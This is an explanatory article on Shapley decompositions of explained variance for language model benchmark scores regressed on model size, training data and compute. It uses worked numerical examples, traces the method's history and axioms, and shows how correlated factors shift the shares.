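# Dividing AI benchmark gains among model size, training data and compute: Shapley shares of explained variance and the effect of correlated factors

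## What is being divided, and why the order matters

A Shapley decomposition of explained variance splits the fit of a statistical regression among its input factors. Researchers who study progress in AI apply it to benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the fraction it gets right. Scores differ a great deal between language models, which also differ in size, amount of training text and amount of computation used in training. A regression can relate the scores to these factors, and people then usually want to know how much of the result to credit to each factor.

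Each factor's share of the explained variance would be easy to calculate and uncontroversial if the factors varied independently, but they usually don't. A developer with a larger budget tends to train a larger model on more data, so the credit for size depends on whether the analyst adds size to the regression before or after data. The Shapley method averages each factor's credit over every possible order.

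### Scores, size, data and compute

Model size, written N, is the number of trained parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. Training data, D, is the number of tokens (word pieces) or images that the model trains on. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the three are tied together by a rule of thumb:

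C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains where the six comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, with the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which requires about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

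The rule is rough but not bad. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues put the simple estimate at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count at 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. More care is needed with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. For those, N in the formula has to be the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the figures for a number of open models, among them these:

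| Model | Size (N) | Training data (D) | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 9 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in all | 17 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Trinity Large has fifty times as many total parameters as Qwen3-8B, but it took less compute to train. An analyst who regresses scores on "size" therefore chooses a measure of size before calculating any shares.

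These quantities range over several powers of ten, so analysts work with their logarithms, which makes a doubling count the same wherever it starts. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum: log C = log 6 + log N + log D. If the analyst computed C from the formula, log N and log D determine log C exactly, and a regression cannot estimate separate coefficients for all three. This problem is called exact collinearity. The example below therefore leaves out compute and uses only size and data.

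The score also needs a transformation, because it is confined between 0 and 1 and tends to trace an S-shaped curve against log compute. Converting a score y to its log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), roughly straightens the curve. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 90% only to 96%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this form after correcting the scores for random guessing.

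With size and data as the factors, the regression is

log-odds score = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + error

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Explained variance, R², is the fraction by which this sum is smaller than it would be if one predicted the average score for every model. If the regression reduces the sum by 60%, R² is 0.6. Adding a factor can never lower R², because least squares can give the new factor a coefficient of zero. A factor's marginal contribution is the rise in R² when it is added to the factors already in the regression. "Explained" means that the factor helps predict which models score high, which it can do without causing the high scores.

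### Differences among many models, and the gain from one model to the next

Researchers use Shapley's method to divide two different quantities, which are easy to confuse.

Mertens and colleagues divide variance, the spread of scores across a set of models, for 809 language models. Other studies divide a gain, the improvement from an old model to a new one, into the parts that came from compute, data and better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) do this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) do it for pairs of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

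The answers can differ widely. If fifty models were all trained on 15 trillion tokens, data accounts for none of the variance in their scores, because D doesn't vary. Yet each model may owe much of its lead over some older model to having been trained on more tokens. A factor's share of variance depends both on how it affects scores and on how much it differs across the models in the sample.

Order matters in both cases, but for different reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu start from a fitted function that predicts accuracy from the year, the data and the compute, and imagine replacing the old model's values with the new model's, one at a time. The fraction of the improvement that falls to each variable depends on the order of the replacements, so they average over all six. Correlation has no part in this, because there are only two models in the comparison. The trouble is the curve. Suppose the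 old model has a log-odds score of −1, and that the new model's size and its data each add 1.5. The predicted score then goes from 27% to 62% to 88%. Whichever factor the analyst switches first gets 35 percentage points and the other gets 26, although on the log-odds scale they did exactly the same. (Divide the gain in log-odds instead and, in this example, the order stops mattering.)

With variance the log-odds scale is no help. There the dependence on order comes from the factors moving together.

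### One regression, two orders

Take a made-up set of models and standardise everything: subtract the average from each variable and divide by its standard deviation, so that the log-odds score, log N and log D all have variance 1. Suppose the regression coefficient is 0.6 on log N and 0.2 on log D. Of two models with the same amount of data, the one that is a standard deviation larger has a predicted score 0.6 standard deviations higher. Suppose also that log N and log D correlate at 0.9. The explained variance is then

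0.6² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.216 = 0.616

The 0.36 term depends only on size, and the 0.04 term only on data. The 0.216 term arises because larger models in this set also tend to be trained on more data, so the two effects add together in the same models. It depends on both factors, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

When size enters first, without data, its coefficient includes most of data's effect as well as its own. This is because a model one standard deviation above average in log N is, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above average in log D. The coefficient is therefore 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78, and size explains 0.78² = 0.608 of the variance. Adding data next raises that by only 0.008.

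If data enters first, it gets most of the explained variance instead. Data alone has a slope of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, which gives an explained variance of 0.548. Size then adds 0.068. We can also calculate this gain directly. Log D predicts 81% of the variation in log N (0.9 squared), so only the remaining 19% is new information. Multiplying that by the square of size's coefficient (0.6 squared) gives 0.36 × 0.19 = 0.068.

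| Order of entry | Size | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size first, then data | 0.608 (99%) | 0.008 (1%) | 0.616 |
| Data first, then size | 0.068 (11%) | 0.548 (89%) | 0.616 |
| Average of the two | 0.338 (55%) | 0.278 (45%) | 0.616 |

Every row has the same models, coefficients and total. Size accounts for either 99% or 11% of the explained variance, and both figures are correct, because the share depends on the order in which the factors are added.

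*Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) gives the general expressions for two standardised factors with coefficients b₁ and b₂ and correlation r. The factor with coefficient b₁ contributes b₁² + 2b₁b₂r + b₂²r² when it enters first and b₁²(1 − r²) when it enters second. Grömping points out that the first factor is credited with the whole mixed term, 2b₁b₂r, and with some of what the other factor would have contributed alone. In the example, size entering first is credited with its own 0.36, the mixed 0.216, and 0.032 of the 0.04 that involves only data. When r is zero, both expressions equal b₁², so the order doesn't matter for uncorrelated factors.

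*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) illustrates the two-factor case with two overlapping circles, which offer another way to see the average. The explained variance has a part that only size can account for (0.068), a part that only data can account for (0.008), and an overlap that either can account for (0.540, or 88% of the explained variance). The factor that enters first is credited with the whole overlap. Averaging the two orders gives each factor half of it, so size's share is 0.068 + 0.270 = 0.338.

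Most of the 55% for size comes from a rule that splits the overlap equally. Only 11% can be attributed to size alone. Whether an equal split is right is a question about fairness or causes, which the regression output doesn't settle.

The average is the Shapley share. With more factors, the share is still the mean rise in R² when the factor enters, taken over every ordering. Three factors have 6 orderings and ten have more than 3.6 million. But the rise depends only on which factors are already in, not on their order, so Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, count just 1,024 regressions for ten factors, one for each subset. They also distinguish a factor's share of the explained variance from its share of the total variance, which matters when comparing published figures. The 0.338 for size is 55% of the variance the regression explains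 but 34% of the total variance in scores, because the regression leaves 38% unexplained.

### From Darlington's review to the Shapley value

Psychologists, ecologists, economists and market researchers have the same problem whenever they work with observational data. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, traces attempts to solve it back to Sewall Wright's work on causal paths in 1921.

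In 1968 Richard Darlington reviewed the measures then available. Grömping lists four of them, which all agree when the factors are uncorrelated. In the running example, where size and data are correlated, they give different values for size. "Usefulness", the rise in R² when a factor enters last, is 0.068. The squared correlation with the outcome is 0.608, and the squared standardised coefficient is 0.36. The product of that coefficient and the correlation, which Paul Hoffman proposed in 1960, is 0.468. Only Hoffman's measure, summed over size and data, equals the 0.616 that the regression explains, but most authors have rejected it because it can give a factor a negative share.

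Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed the current form of averaging over orderings in their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to Bivariate and Multivariate Analysis*. The regression literature calls the measure LMG, after their initials. Few people noticed it, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to the burden of computing it at the time. Owen and Prieur (2016) remark in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that the book has become hard to find.

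William Kruskal brought the idea to wider notice in 1987. He thought that when the factors have a known and relevant order, one can reasonably credit the first with what it explains, the next with its part of what remains, and so on. When no such order exists, he averaged over all orderings. Size and data seem to have no such order, since a developer generally settles both before training starts. Kruskal's main version differs from LMG in measuring each later contribution as a proportion of the variance still unexplained. In the running example, this gives size 0.380 and data 0.284, which add up to 0.663 rather than 0.616, so anyone who wants shares of a fixed total needs LMG.

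Other researchers then reinvented the LMG method several times. Albert Chevan and Michael Sutherland published it in 1991 as hierarchical partitioning and extended it to other kinds of regression. David Budescu's 1993 dominance analysis produces, among other things, exactly the LMG contributions. Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin derived the method from game theory in 2001. Grömping thinks each field built its own version because there was no accepted mainstream method.

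The link to game theory had been made nine years earlier, in 1992, when John Stufken, commenting on Chevan and Sutherland, noted that their procedure was equivalent to the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley had introduced this value in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Here the factors are the players, and the R² of each subset of factors corresponds to what a group of players can earn together. Grömping lists Stufken among those with reservations about the benefit of measuring relative importance at all. But the equivalence gave the method a more principled justification, because Shapley had derived his value from a short list of conditions that a division ought to meet. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had offered what Grömping calls a "quite ad hoc" justification for their average.

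## The axioms that single out the average over orderings

Shapley's theorem is about cooperative games, in which every subset of the players could earn some amount by itself. In a regression, the factors are the players, and the amount v(S) that a subset S earns is the R² of the regression that uses only the factors in S. The empty subset has value zero, because a regression without factors predicts the average score for every model. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if a measure of fit isn't zero for the empty subset, as with the log-likelihood, the contributions don't add up to the fit of the full regression.

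With p factors there are p! orderings, and the Shapley value of factor i is the average rise in R² when i enters:

φᵢ = (1/p!) × Σ over orderings [v(factors before i, and i) − v(factors before i)]

Many terms in this sum are identical, since the arrangement of the factors before i makes no difference. If S contains s factors, there are s! ways to arrange them in front of i and (p − s − 1)! ways to arrange the remaining factors behind it. Collecting the identical terms gives

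φᵢ = Σ over subsets S without i [s!(p − s − 1)!/p!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

which has 2^(p−1) terms, or 512 for ten factors.

Adding a third factor, release date, to the made-up models from the previous section illustrates both formulas. Researchers often use release date as a stand-in for algorithmic progress (better performance from the same size, data and compute). Suppose it correlates at 0.5 with log N, at 0.6 with log D and at 0.58 with the log-odds score. The R² values are 0.608 for size alone, 0.548 for data alone, 0.336 for date alone, 0.616 for size and data, 0.577 for data and date, 0.657 for size and date, and 0.657 for all three.

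| Order of entry | Size | Data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, data, date | 0.608 | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Size, date, data | 0.608 | 0.000 | 0.048 |
| Data, size, date | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.041 |
| Data, date, size | 0.080 | 0.548 | 0.029 |
| Date, size, data | 0.320 | 0.000 | 0.336 |
| Date, data, size | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.336 |
| Average | 0.294 (45%) | 0.224 (34%) | 0.138 (21%) |

Every row sums to 0.657, apart from rounding. The subset formula also gives 0.294 for size, as a weighted sum of four rises in explained variance: 0.608 when size enters alone (weight 1/3), 0.068 after data (1/6), 0.320 after date (1/6) and 0.080 after both (1/3).

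The weights are largest when a factor enters first or last. Grömping gives an equivalent calculation that shows why. It averages the rises over all subsets of the same size, then averages those averages, so each subset size counts equally, however many subsets it has. With ten factors, the rise when a factor enters first has a weight of 1/10, but its rise when added to any particular set of four others has a weight of only 1/1,260.

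### Four conditions on a division

Nothing so far says why anyone should take this average and not some other. The usual justification is a set of four axioms, which Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, states formally for games in general. For a regression they come to this:

- Efficiency: the factors' contributions sum to the R² of the full regression.
- Symmetry: if two factors raise R² by the same amount whichever other factors are already in, their contributions are equal.
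- Null player: a factor that never raises R², whichever factors are already in, has a contribution of zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two tables of R² values entry by entry, a factor's contribution in the combined table is the sum of its contributions in the two separate tables.

(Shapley himself needed only three, because he expressed efficiency and the null player condition as one axiom, as the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows.)

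Additivity is probably the least familiar of these axioms. Suppose the same models took a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, and an analyst calculated R² for every subset of factors on each. Under additivity, size's contribution to the average of the two R² values is the average of its two contributions, so the analyst can simply average contributions across benchmarks. This doesn't apply to a regression on the average of the two scores, because the R² of that regression is generally not the average of the two R² values.

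The null player axiom gives a share of zero to a factor that adds nothing to any subset of the other factors, including the empty one. A coefficient of zero in the full regression means only that the factor adds nothing when it enters last. In the three-factor example, the coefficient on data is 0.2 when size is the only other factor, but it falls to exactly zero once release date is included, so data adds 0.000 in both orders where it enters last. Data still explains 0.548 of the variance by itself, so it isn't a null player, and its share is 34%. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) has a similar case, in which an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a Shapley value of 0.2028.

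Real samples contain hardly any exact null players. With 20 models, even a column of random numbers explains about 5% of the variance in scores on average, by chance. An analyst will therefore almost never apply the axiom, although it constrains the mathematics a good deal.

### Symmetry removes the order

An analyst could always enter size first, then data, then date. This rule satisfies efficiency, because the successive increases add up to the full R² (0.608 + 0.008 + 0.041). It satisfies the null player axiom, because a factor that never raises R² gets a contribution of zero wherever it is entered. It also satisfies additivity, because each contribution is a difference between two entries in the table, so adding two tables entry by entry also adds their contributions.

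A single fixed ordering violates symmetry. Suppose the analyst includes size twice, once as the number of parameters and once as the model's file size at two bytes per parameter. The logarithms differ only by a constant, so the two columns are interchangeable in every regression, but whichever comes first gets the entire contribution of size and the other gets zero. A mixture of orderings with unequal weights, say 70% on orderings that start with size, has the same defect in a milder form. Equal weights remove the defect because every ordering with one duplicate ahead of the other is matched by an ordering with the two swapped, so their average shares must be equal.

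In *Variable importance in regression models*, Grömping (2015) lists a closely related requirement called anonymity, under which a factor's importance doesn't depend on its label or position. She notes that statisticians rarely state it because they take it for granted. She calls the fixed-order split unacceptable except in the very rare cases where the factors have a natural order.

Casajus shows that the other axioms are also needed by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it but satisfies the rest. Without efficiency, one could give every factor zero. Without the null player axiom, one could divide the total equally, giving each factor 0.219 in the example. Without additivity, one could divide it equally among the factors that aren't null players, which again gives each factor 0.219 in the example. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom together therefore allow a rule that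 ignores nearly everything in the table of R² values. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) kept efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity plus a scaling condition) but put a weaker condition on null players, and every linear combination of the Shapley value and equal division then qualified.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The standard proof breaks the table of values into simple pieces, called unanimity games, that can be divided in only one way under the axioms. In the unanimity game for a set T, a subset has value 1 if it contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players, so they get nothing. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry, and those amounts sum to 1 by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets 1 divided by the number of members. If the game is worth λ instead of 1, each gets λ divided by that number.

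Any table of values is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and there is only one way to choose the weights. One finds them by starting with the smallest subsets. With just size and data, the weight on size is its R² alone, 0.608, and the weight on data is 0.548. These two would make the pair worth 1.156, but it is actually worth 0.616, so the weight on the pair has to be −0.540. Additivity then says to divide each piece separately and add up:

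size: 0.608 − 0.540/2 = 0.338

data: 0.548 − 0.540/2 = 0.278

These are the averages over the two orders from the previous section, and the −0.540 is the overlap between size and data, which single-factor regressions count twice. The axioms determined the result at every step, so at most one rule can satisfy them. The average over orderings satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

Pintér points out in *Regression games* that a unanimity game on two or more factors can't be a table of R² values. If size and data each have an R² of zero alone, both are uncorrelated with the score, and so is any weighted sum of them. Their joint R² is therefore zero, not the 1 that the unanimity game requires. A negative weight on the game doesn't help, because R² would then have to fall when a factor is added. The original theorem doesn't quite fit regressions either. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley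 value* notes that Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which the value of two separate groups together is at least the sum of their values apart. R² is not superadditive here, because size and data have a joint R² of 0.616 while their individual R² values sum to 1.156.

The proof applies the axioms to tables that no regression could produce, and an analyst who accepts the axioms for regressions might have no opinion about such tables. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that to fix the value of one given game, it is enough to apply the axioms to its subgames (the same table with some factors struck out) and to sums and differences of those subgames. This narrows the problem, but the differences can still be tables that no regression produces. Pintér avoids the problem by using a different set of axioms.

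### Monotonicity in place of additivity

That set comes from *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), which keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces additivity and the null player axiom with one condition, strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, the player's allocation must be at least as large in that game too. A player's allocation therefore depends only on the player's own marginal contributions, because if these are the same in both games, neither allocation can be smaller than the other.

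The null player result then follows. In a game where every subset is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that game, all zero, and so also gets zero. For the rest of the proof, Young writes a game as a symmetric game minus a number of unanimity components and uses induction on the number of components. A player missing from some component would have the same marginal contributions without it, so a game with fewer components already determines that player's allocation. Players who belong to every component are interchangeable, so they divide what is left equally.

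Requiring that allocations depend only on a player's own marginal contributions is weaker than requiring the traditional additivity and null player axioms. Casajus proves that those two axioms together imply this condition, and gives examples to show that the reverse doesn't hold. Pintér then proves that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity single out the Shapley value even if one imposes them only on regressions. Young's argument doesn't carry over to that narrower class, so Pintér had to use a different one.

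Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, build their case for splitting R² on these three conditions. They think one should judge a method by its properties and not by how appealing its formula looks. Efficiency says what is to be divided. Monotonicity identifies performance with marginal contributions, which practically every approach in the literature already uses in some way. Equal treatment, their name for symmetry, gives the same amount to factors that perform equally. Anyone who accepts all three has no choice of method left. (For factors that come in groups they recommend a generalisation, the Owen value.)

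Monotonicity is reasonable for contributions that sum to R², but not for shares that must sum to 100%. Suppose size and data are uncorrelated and contribute 0.30 and 0.10 to R² in one set of models, and 0.36 each in another. Size explains more in the second set, but its share of the explained variance drops from 75% to 50% because data's contribution rose by more. A lower percentage in one published result than in another is therefore not evidence that the factor has become a worse predictor.

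They apply the method to the wages of 850 German men, using a regression with an R² of 0.501. Education and a short test of cognitive ability, taken as a group, account for a third of that, or about 17% of the total variance in log wages. Resampling the data gives a 90% confidence interval of 14% to 20% for this figure. The axioms can't supply such an interval because they determine only how to divide a given table of R² values, not how much that table would change with another sample.

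Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, note that a single condition called balanced contributions can replace symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom without changing the resulting value. For any two players, adding the second must change the first's share by the same amount as adding the first changes the second's. In the two-factor regression, size's share falls from 0.608 to 0.338 when data is added, and data's share falls from 0.548 to 0.278 when size is added, a loss of 0.270 in each case.

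### Objections

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether conditions meant for dividing money among players make sense for a statistical model. They ask why it should matter how a factor behaves in every possible subset when most subsets make poor models. In the three-factor example, nobody who had the data on size would predict scores from release date alone. Yet when size's contribution is averaged over orderings, the rise in explained variance from adding size to release date has a weight of one sixth, and the rise from adding size to an empty regression has a weight of one third.

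This is a serious objection, and Huettner and Sunder more or less concede its premise. They write that the method assumes all the submodels provide useful information, and that it doesn't identify causal mechanisms when factors are correlated. The best answer is probably the one Grömping attributes to David Budescu and to Jeff Johnson and James LeBreton, who wanted a measure of importance to reflect what a factor explains alone, what it adds to all the others, and what it adds to the subsets in between. Such a measure requires looking at small regressions, which are unnecessary for someone who only wants to know how much less the full regression would explain without a factor.

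Verdinelli and Wasserman also doubt that importance should add up at all. Dropping size from the two-factor regression lowers R² by 0.068, dropping data lowers it by 0.008, and dropping both lowers it by 0.616. The first two numbers need not sum to the third, because each measures the effect of a different change to the regression. Efficiency forces the contributions to sum to the total, but a contribution then no longer corresponds to any one comparison between regressions. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning, whereas the loss from dropping a factor does. For R² this is only partly right. A contribution of 0.294 does have a unit, the fraction of total variance, but it is an average over four different rises in R², none of which equals 0.294.

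They propose other axioms. A factor's importance should be zero exactly when the prediction doesn't depend on it, it should be unaffected by correlation with other factors, and in a linear regression it should equal the squared coefficient. In the two-factor example, size gets 0.36 and data gets 0.04, for a total of 0.40. Neither factor gets the 0.216 that comes from their correlation. The disagreement is therefore less about mathematics than about whether that 0.216 must be divided between the factors.

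Fryer and colleagues instead criticize the use of Shapley values to select factors. They had met people in universities and industry who ranked factors by Shapley value, kept the top few, and cited the axioms as a guarantee that this was sound. They construct a game in which player 1 earns nothing alone, while players 2 and 3 earn 7 each alone and still only 7 together. Any group with player 1 and at least one other player earns 10. The Shapley values of players 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 4. Keeping the two players with the highest values leaves players 2 and 3, who earn 7, although either of them with player 1 would have earned 10.

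Regressions can behave like this. Let factors 2 and 3 be duplicates that each explain 70% of the variance in the score, and let factor 1 be uncorrelated with the score but share 30% of its variance with them. Adding factor 1 to a regression on factor 2 then removes the irrelevant part of factor 2, and the two together explain all of the variance. In another of their games, the players' values are 1, 3 and 6, although player 3 alone earns the full 10. Three successively noisier measurements of the same quantity would give the same kind of table.

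Shapley values can still be used to divide credit, but that is a different task from choosing which factors to keep. If a factor has the largest share, that doesn't mean it should be kept.

Defenders answer these objections mostly on practical grounds. In her 2007 paper, Grömping observes that customers of statistical analysis often ask for R² to be split among the factors, and her later review adds that they typically expect non-negative portions. Averaging over orderings always gives non-negative portions, since R² never falls when a factor enters, whereas Paul Hoffman's product measure can give negative ones. This is a fair defence of efficiency, but it doesn't single out the Shapley value, because a fixed order also gives non-negative portions that sum to the total. To derive the average over orderings, one still needs symmetry, together with either monotonicity or both additivity and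 the null player axiom, and few users have asked for these properties.

An axiomatic foundation isn't unique to the Shapley value, either. John Pratt derived Hoffman's measure from a list of axioms that it alone satisfies. One of them is awkward for the Shapley value. If an analyst replaces a group of factors with an equivalent set of combinations of them, the group's importance relative to the other factors shouldn't change. Size and data are an obvious case, because one can describe a model by its parameters and its tokens, or equally well by its parameters and its tokens per parameter. The predictions and the R² are identical. But if log N and log D vary equally widely in the made-up sample, the Shapley shares are these:

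| How the regression measures data | Size | Data | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Tokens per parameter | 68% | 2% | 30% |

Release date's share rises by nine percentage points although nobody changed that factor. Under Hoffman's measure its share is 22% either way. Grömping rejects Pratt's axiom because rewriting a group of factors also changes their correlations with the factors outside the group, so one shouldn't expect the group's share to stay the same. She may be right, but then the shares depend on how the analyst chooses to write the factors before any of Shapley's axioms apply. She concludes that there is "still no convincing theoretical basis" for importance measures in general, but that some are useful for a crude assessment when no good theory of the subject is available.

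## What correlation does to the shares

A factor's Shapley share depends on how strongly the factor is correlated with the others, even when its effect on scores stays the same. In the running example, the regression coefficients are 0.6 on log N and 0.2 on log D. Size gets 90% of the explained variance if size and data are uncorrelated, and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. Under perfect correlation, almost any other coefficients would also give size 50%. Shares can also change a lot when an analyst adds a column that contains no new information, such as training compute when size and data are already in the regression.

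Some statisticians consider this a defect and others a sensible precaution. The algebra for two factors is short and makes it easier to judge who is right.

### The formula for two factors

Let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of the two factors, b₁ and b₂ their coefficients, and r their correlation. The first section gave a factor's contribution in each order for standardised factors. With the variances written out, factor 1 contributes this when it enters first:

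b₁²v₁ + 2b₁b₂√(v₁v₂)r + b₂²v₂r²

and this when it enters second:

b₁²v₁(1 − r²)

Grömping averages the two to get the Shapley contribution of factor 1:

b₁²v₁ + b₁b₂√(v₁v₂)r + ½(b₂²v₂ − b₁²v₁)r²

The first term, b₁²v₁, is factor 1's own effect, which is all it would explain if the factors were uncorrelated. The middle term is factor 1's half of the joint term, which exists only because the two factors move together, and factor 2 gets the other half.

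The last term is a transfer from the factor with the larger own effect to the factor with the smaller one. It arises because whichever factor enters first also picks up some of the other's own effect. At a correlation of 0.9, size picks up 0.032 from data in this way, and data picks up 0.292 from size. Averaging over the two orders halves both amounts. Size therefore gains 0.016 and loses 0.146, a net transfer to data of 0.130. Adding up the three terms gives

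size: 0.36 + 0.108 − 0.130 = 0.338

data: 0.04 + 0.108 + 0.130 = 0.278

These are the averages from the first section. Nearly half of data's contribution is transferred from size, and only 14% is data's own effect. Because the last term squares r, the transfer goes in the same direction whether the correlation is positive or negative.

Iooss and Prieur (2017) reach the same formula in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. They study which uncertain inputs make the output vary in computer simulations of physical systems. They also show that when b₂ is zero, so that factor 2 has no effect on the output, factor 2 still gets r²/2 of the explained variance, which is 40.5% at a correlation of 0.9.

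### From no correlation to perfect correlation

The table applies the formula to the running example at four correlations. The coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2 in every row.

| Correlation of size and data | Size alone | Size added last | Size's contribution | Data's contribution | Size's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.270 | 0.380 | 0.140 | 73% |
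| 0.9 | 0.608 | 0.068 | 0.338 | 0.278 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 50% |

(The score has variance 1 in every row, so the unexplained part shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36 as the correlation rises. Holding the unexplained part fixed instead would change R² but not the percentages in the last column.)

Size's contribution stays between 0.32 and 0.38, but its share falls because data's contribution grows eightfold, even though an extra standard deviation of log D raises the predicted score by the same 0.2 in every row. Size's contribution is the average of what it explains when it enters first and when it enters last, and correlation widens the gap between those two figures. With no correlation, both are 0.360. With perfect correlation, size explains 0.640 if it enters first and nothing if it enters last, which average to 0.320. Publishing only the average hides this gap, so it would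 help to publish the other two figures next to it.

Iooss and Prieur call it a "sandwich effect" when a factor's Shapley value lies between the variance it explains alone and the variance it adds when included last. With two factors this always happens, because the Shapley value is the average of those two figures, but with three factors it can fall outside that range. In one of their examples, the output is X₁ + X₂X₃, with X₁ and X₃ correlated. If that correlation is between about 0.66 and 0.77, the Shapley value of X₃ is higher than both figures.

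The shares become less informative about the coefficients as the correlation rises. Suppose the coefficients were swapped, with 0.2 on size and 0.6 on data. Size's share would fall from 90% to 10% if the factors were uncorrelated, from 55% to 45% at a correlation of 0.9, and from 50.5% to 49.5% at 0.99. In most datasets, sampling error would be much larger than that last difference. A nearly even split between two highly correlated factors is therefore very weak evidence that their effects are similar.

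Model size and training data can realistically be perfectly correlated. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same number of tokens per parameter, log D equals log N plus a constant, so size and data each get a 50% share whatever their effects.

A negative correlation first raises size's share, from 90% at zero correlation to 94% at −1/3, then lowers it towards 50% as the correlation becomes more negative. At −1/3, the gain from more data exactly offsets the loss from the smaller models that tend to accompany it, so data alone explains none of the variance. Grömping finds a similar pattern in examples with four factors, where the shares differ most at small negative correlations rather than at zero.

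The transfer takes place only between correlated factors. Suppose a third factor, uncorrelated with both size and data, contributes 0.10. Iooss and Prieur show that such a factor's contribution doesn't depend on the correlation between the other two. In the running example, its percentage would still drop from 20% when size and data are uncorrelated to 14% when their correlation is 0.9, because the total grows.

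The steady move towards 50% as positive correlation increases is also specific to linear regressions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* analyses an output that grows exponentially with a weighted sum of two factors. In that case, as the correlation increases, the stronger factor's share generally rises at first and then drops quickly to 50%.

### Adding compute to size and data

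The first section left compute out of the regression because log C equals log N plus log D plus a constant. A Shapley calculation can include it anyway. Suppose log N and log D vary equally widely. The R² values are then as follows:

| Factors in the regression | R², size and data uncorrelated | R², correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.360 | 0.608 |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.548 |
| Compute | 0.320 | 0.608 |
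| Any two of them | 0.400 | 0.616 |
| All three | 0.400 | 0.616 |

Adding compute to size and data doesn't change R², because any two of the three quantities determine the third. Compute alone explains a lot, but less than any two factors together, because it gives size (log N) and data (log D) equal weight, while the best prediction gives size three times as much weight as data.

When size and data are uncorrelated, compute explains 0.320 if it enters first. It adds 0.040 after size, 0.360 after data and nothing after both. The Shapley weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so compute's contribution is 0.173, or 43% of the explained variance.

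| Regression | Size | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, without compute | 90% | 10% | |
| Uncorrelated, with compute | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Correlation 0.9, without compute | 55% | 45% | |
| Correlation 0.9, with compute | 35% | 30% | 35% |

When size and data are uncorrelated, almost all of compute's 43% comes out of size's share, which falls by 42 percentage points even though the models and the predictions are unchanged. These figures depend on the assumption that log N and log D have equal spreads. If log N varied twice as widely as log D, compute would track size more closely and have the largest share of the three, 49%.

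An ordinary regression output would reveal the problem, because the individual coefficients are no longer identified. One can add any number to the coefficient on log C and subtract it from the other two without changing a single prediction. With all three logarithms in the same units, these equations are equivalent (leaving out the constant):

0.6 log N + 0.2 log D

0.4 log N + 0.2 log C

−0.4 log D + 0.6 log C

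The coefficient on data is positive in the first equation, zero in the second and negative in the third. These results are consistent because the third equation holds compute fixed, so its coefficient describes the effect of training a smaller model on more tokens.

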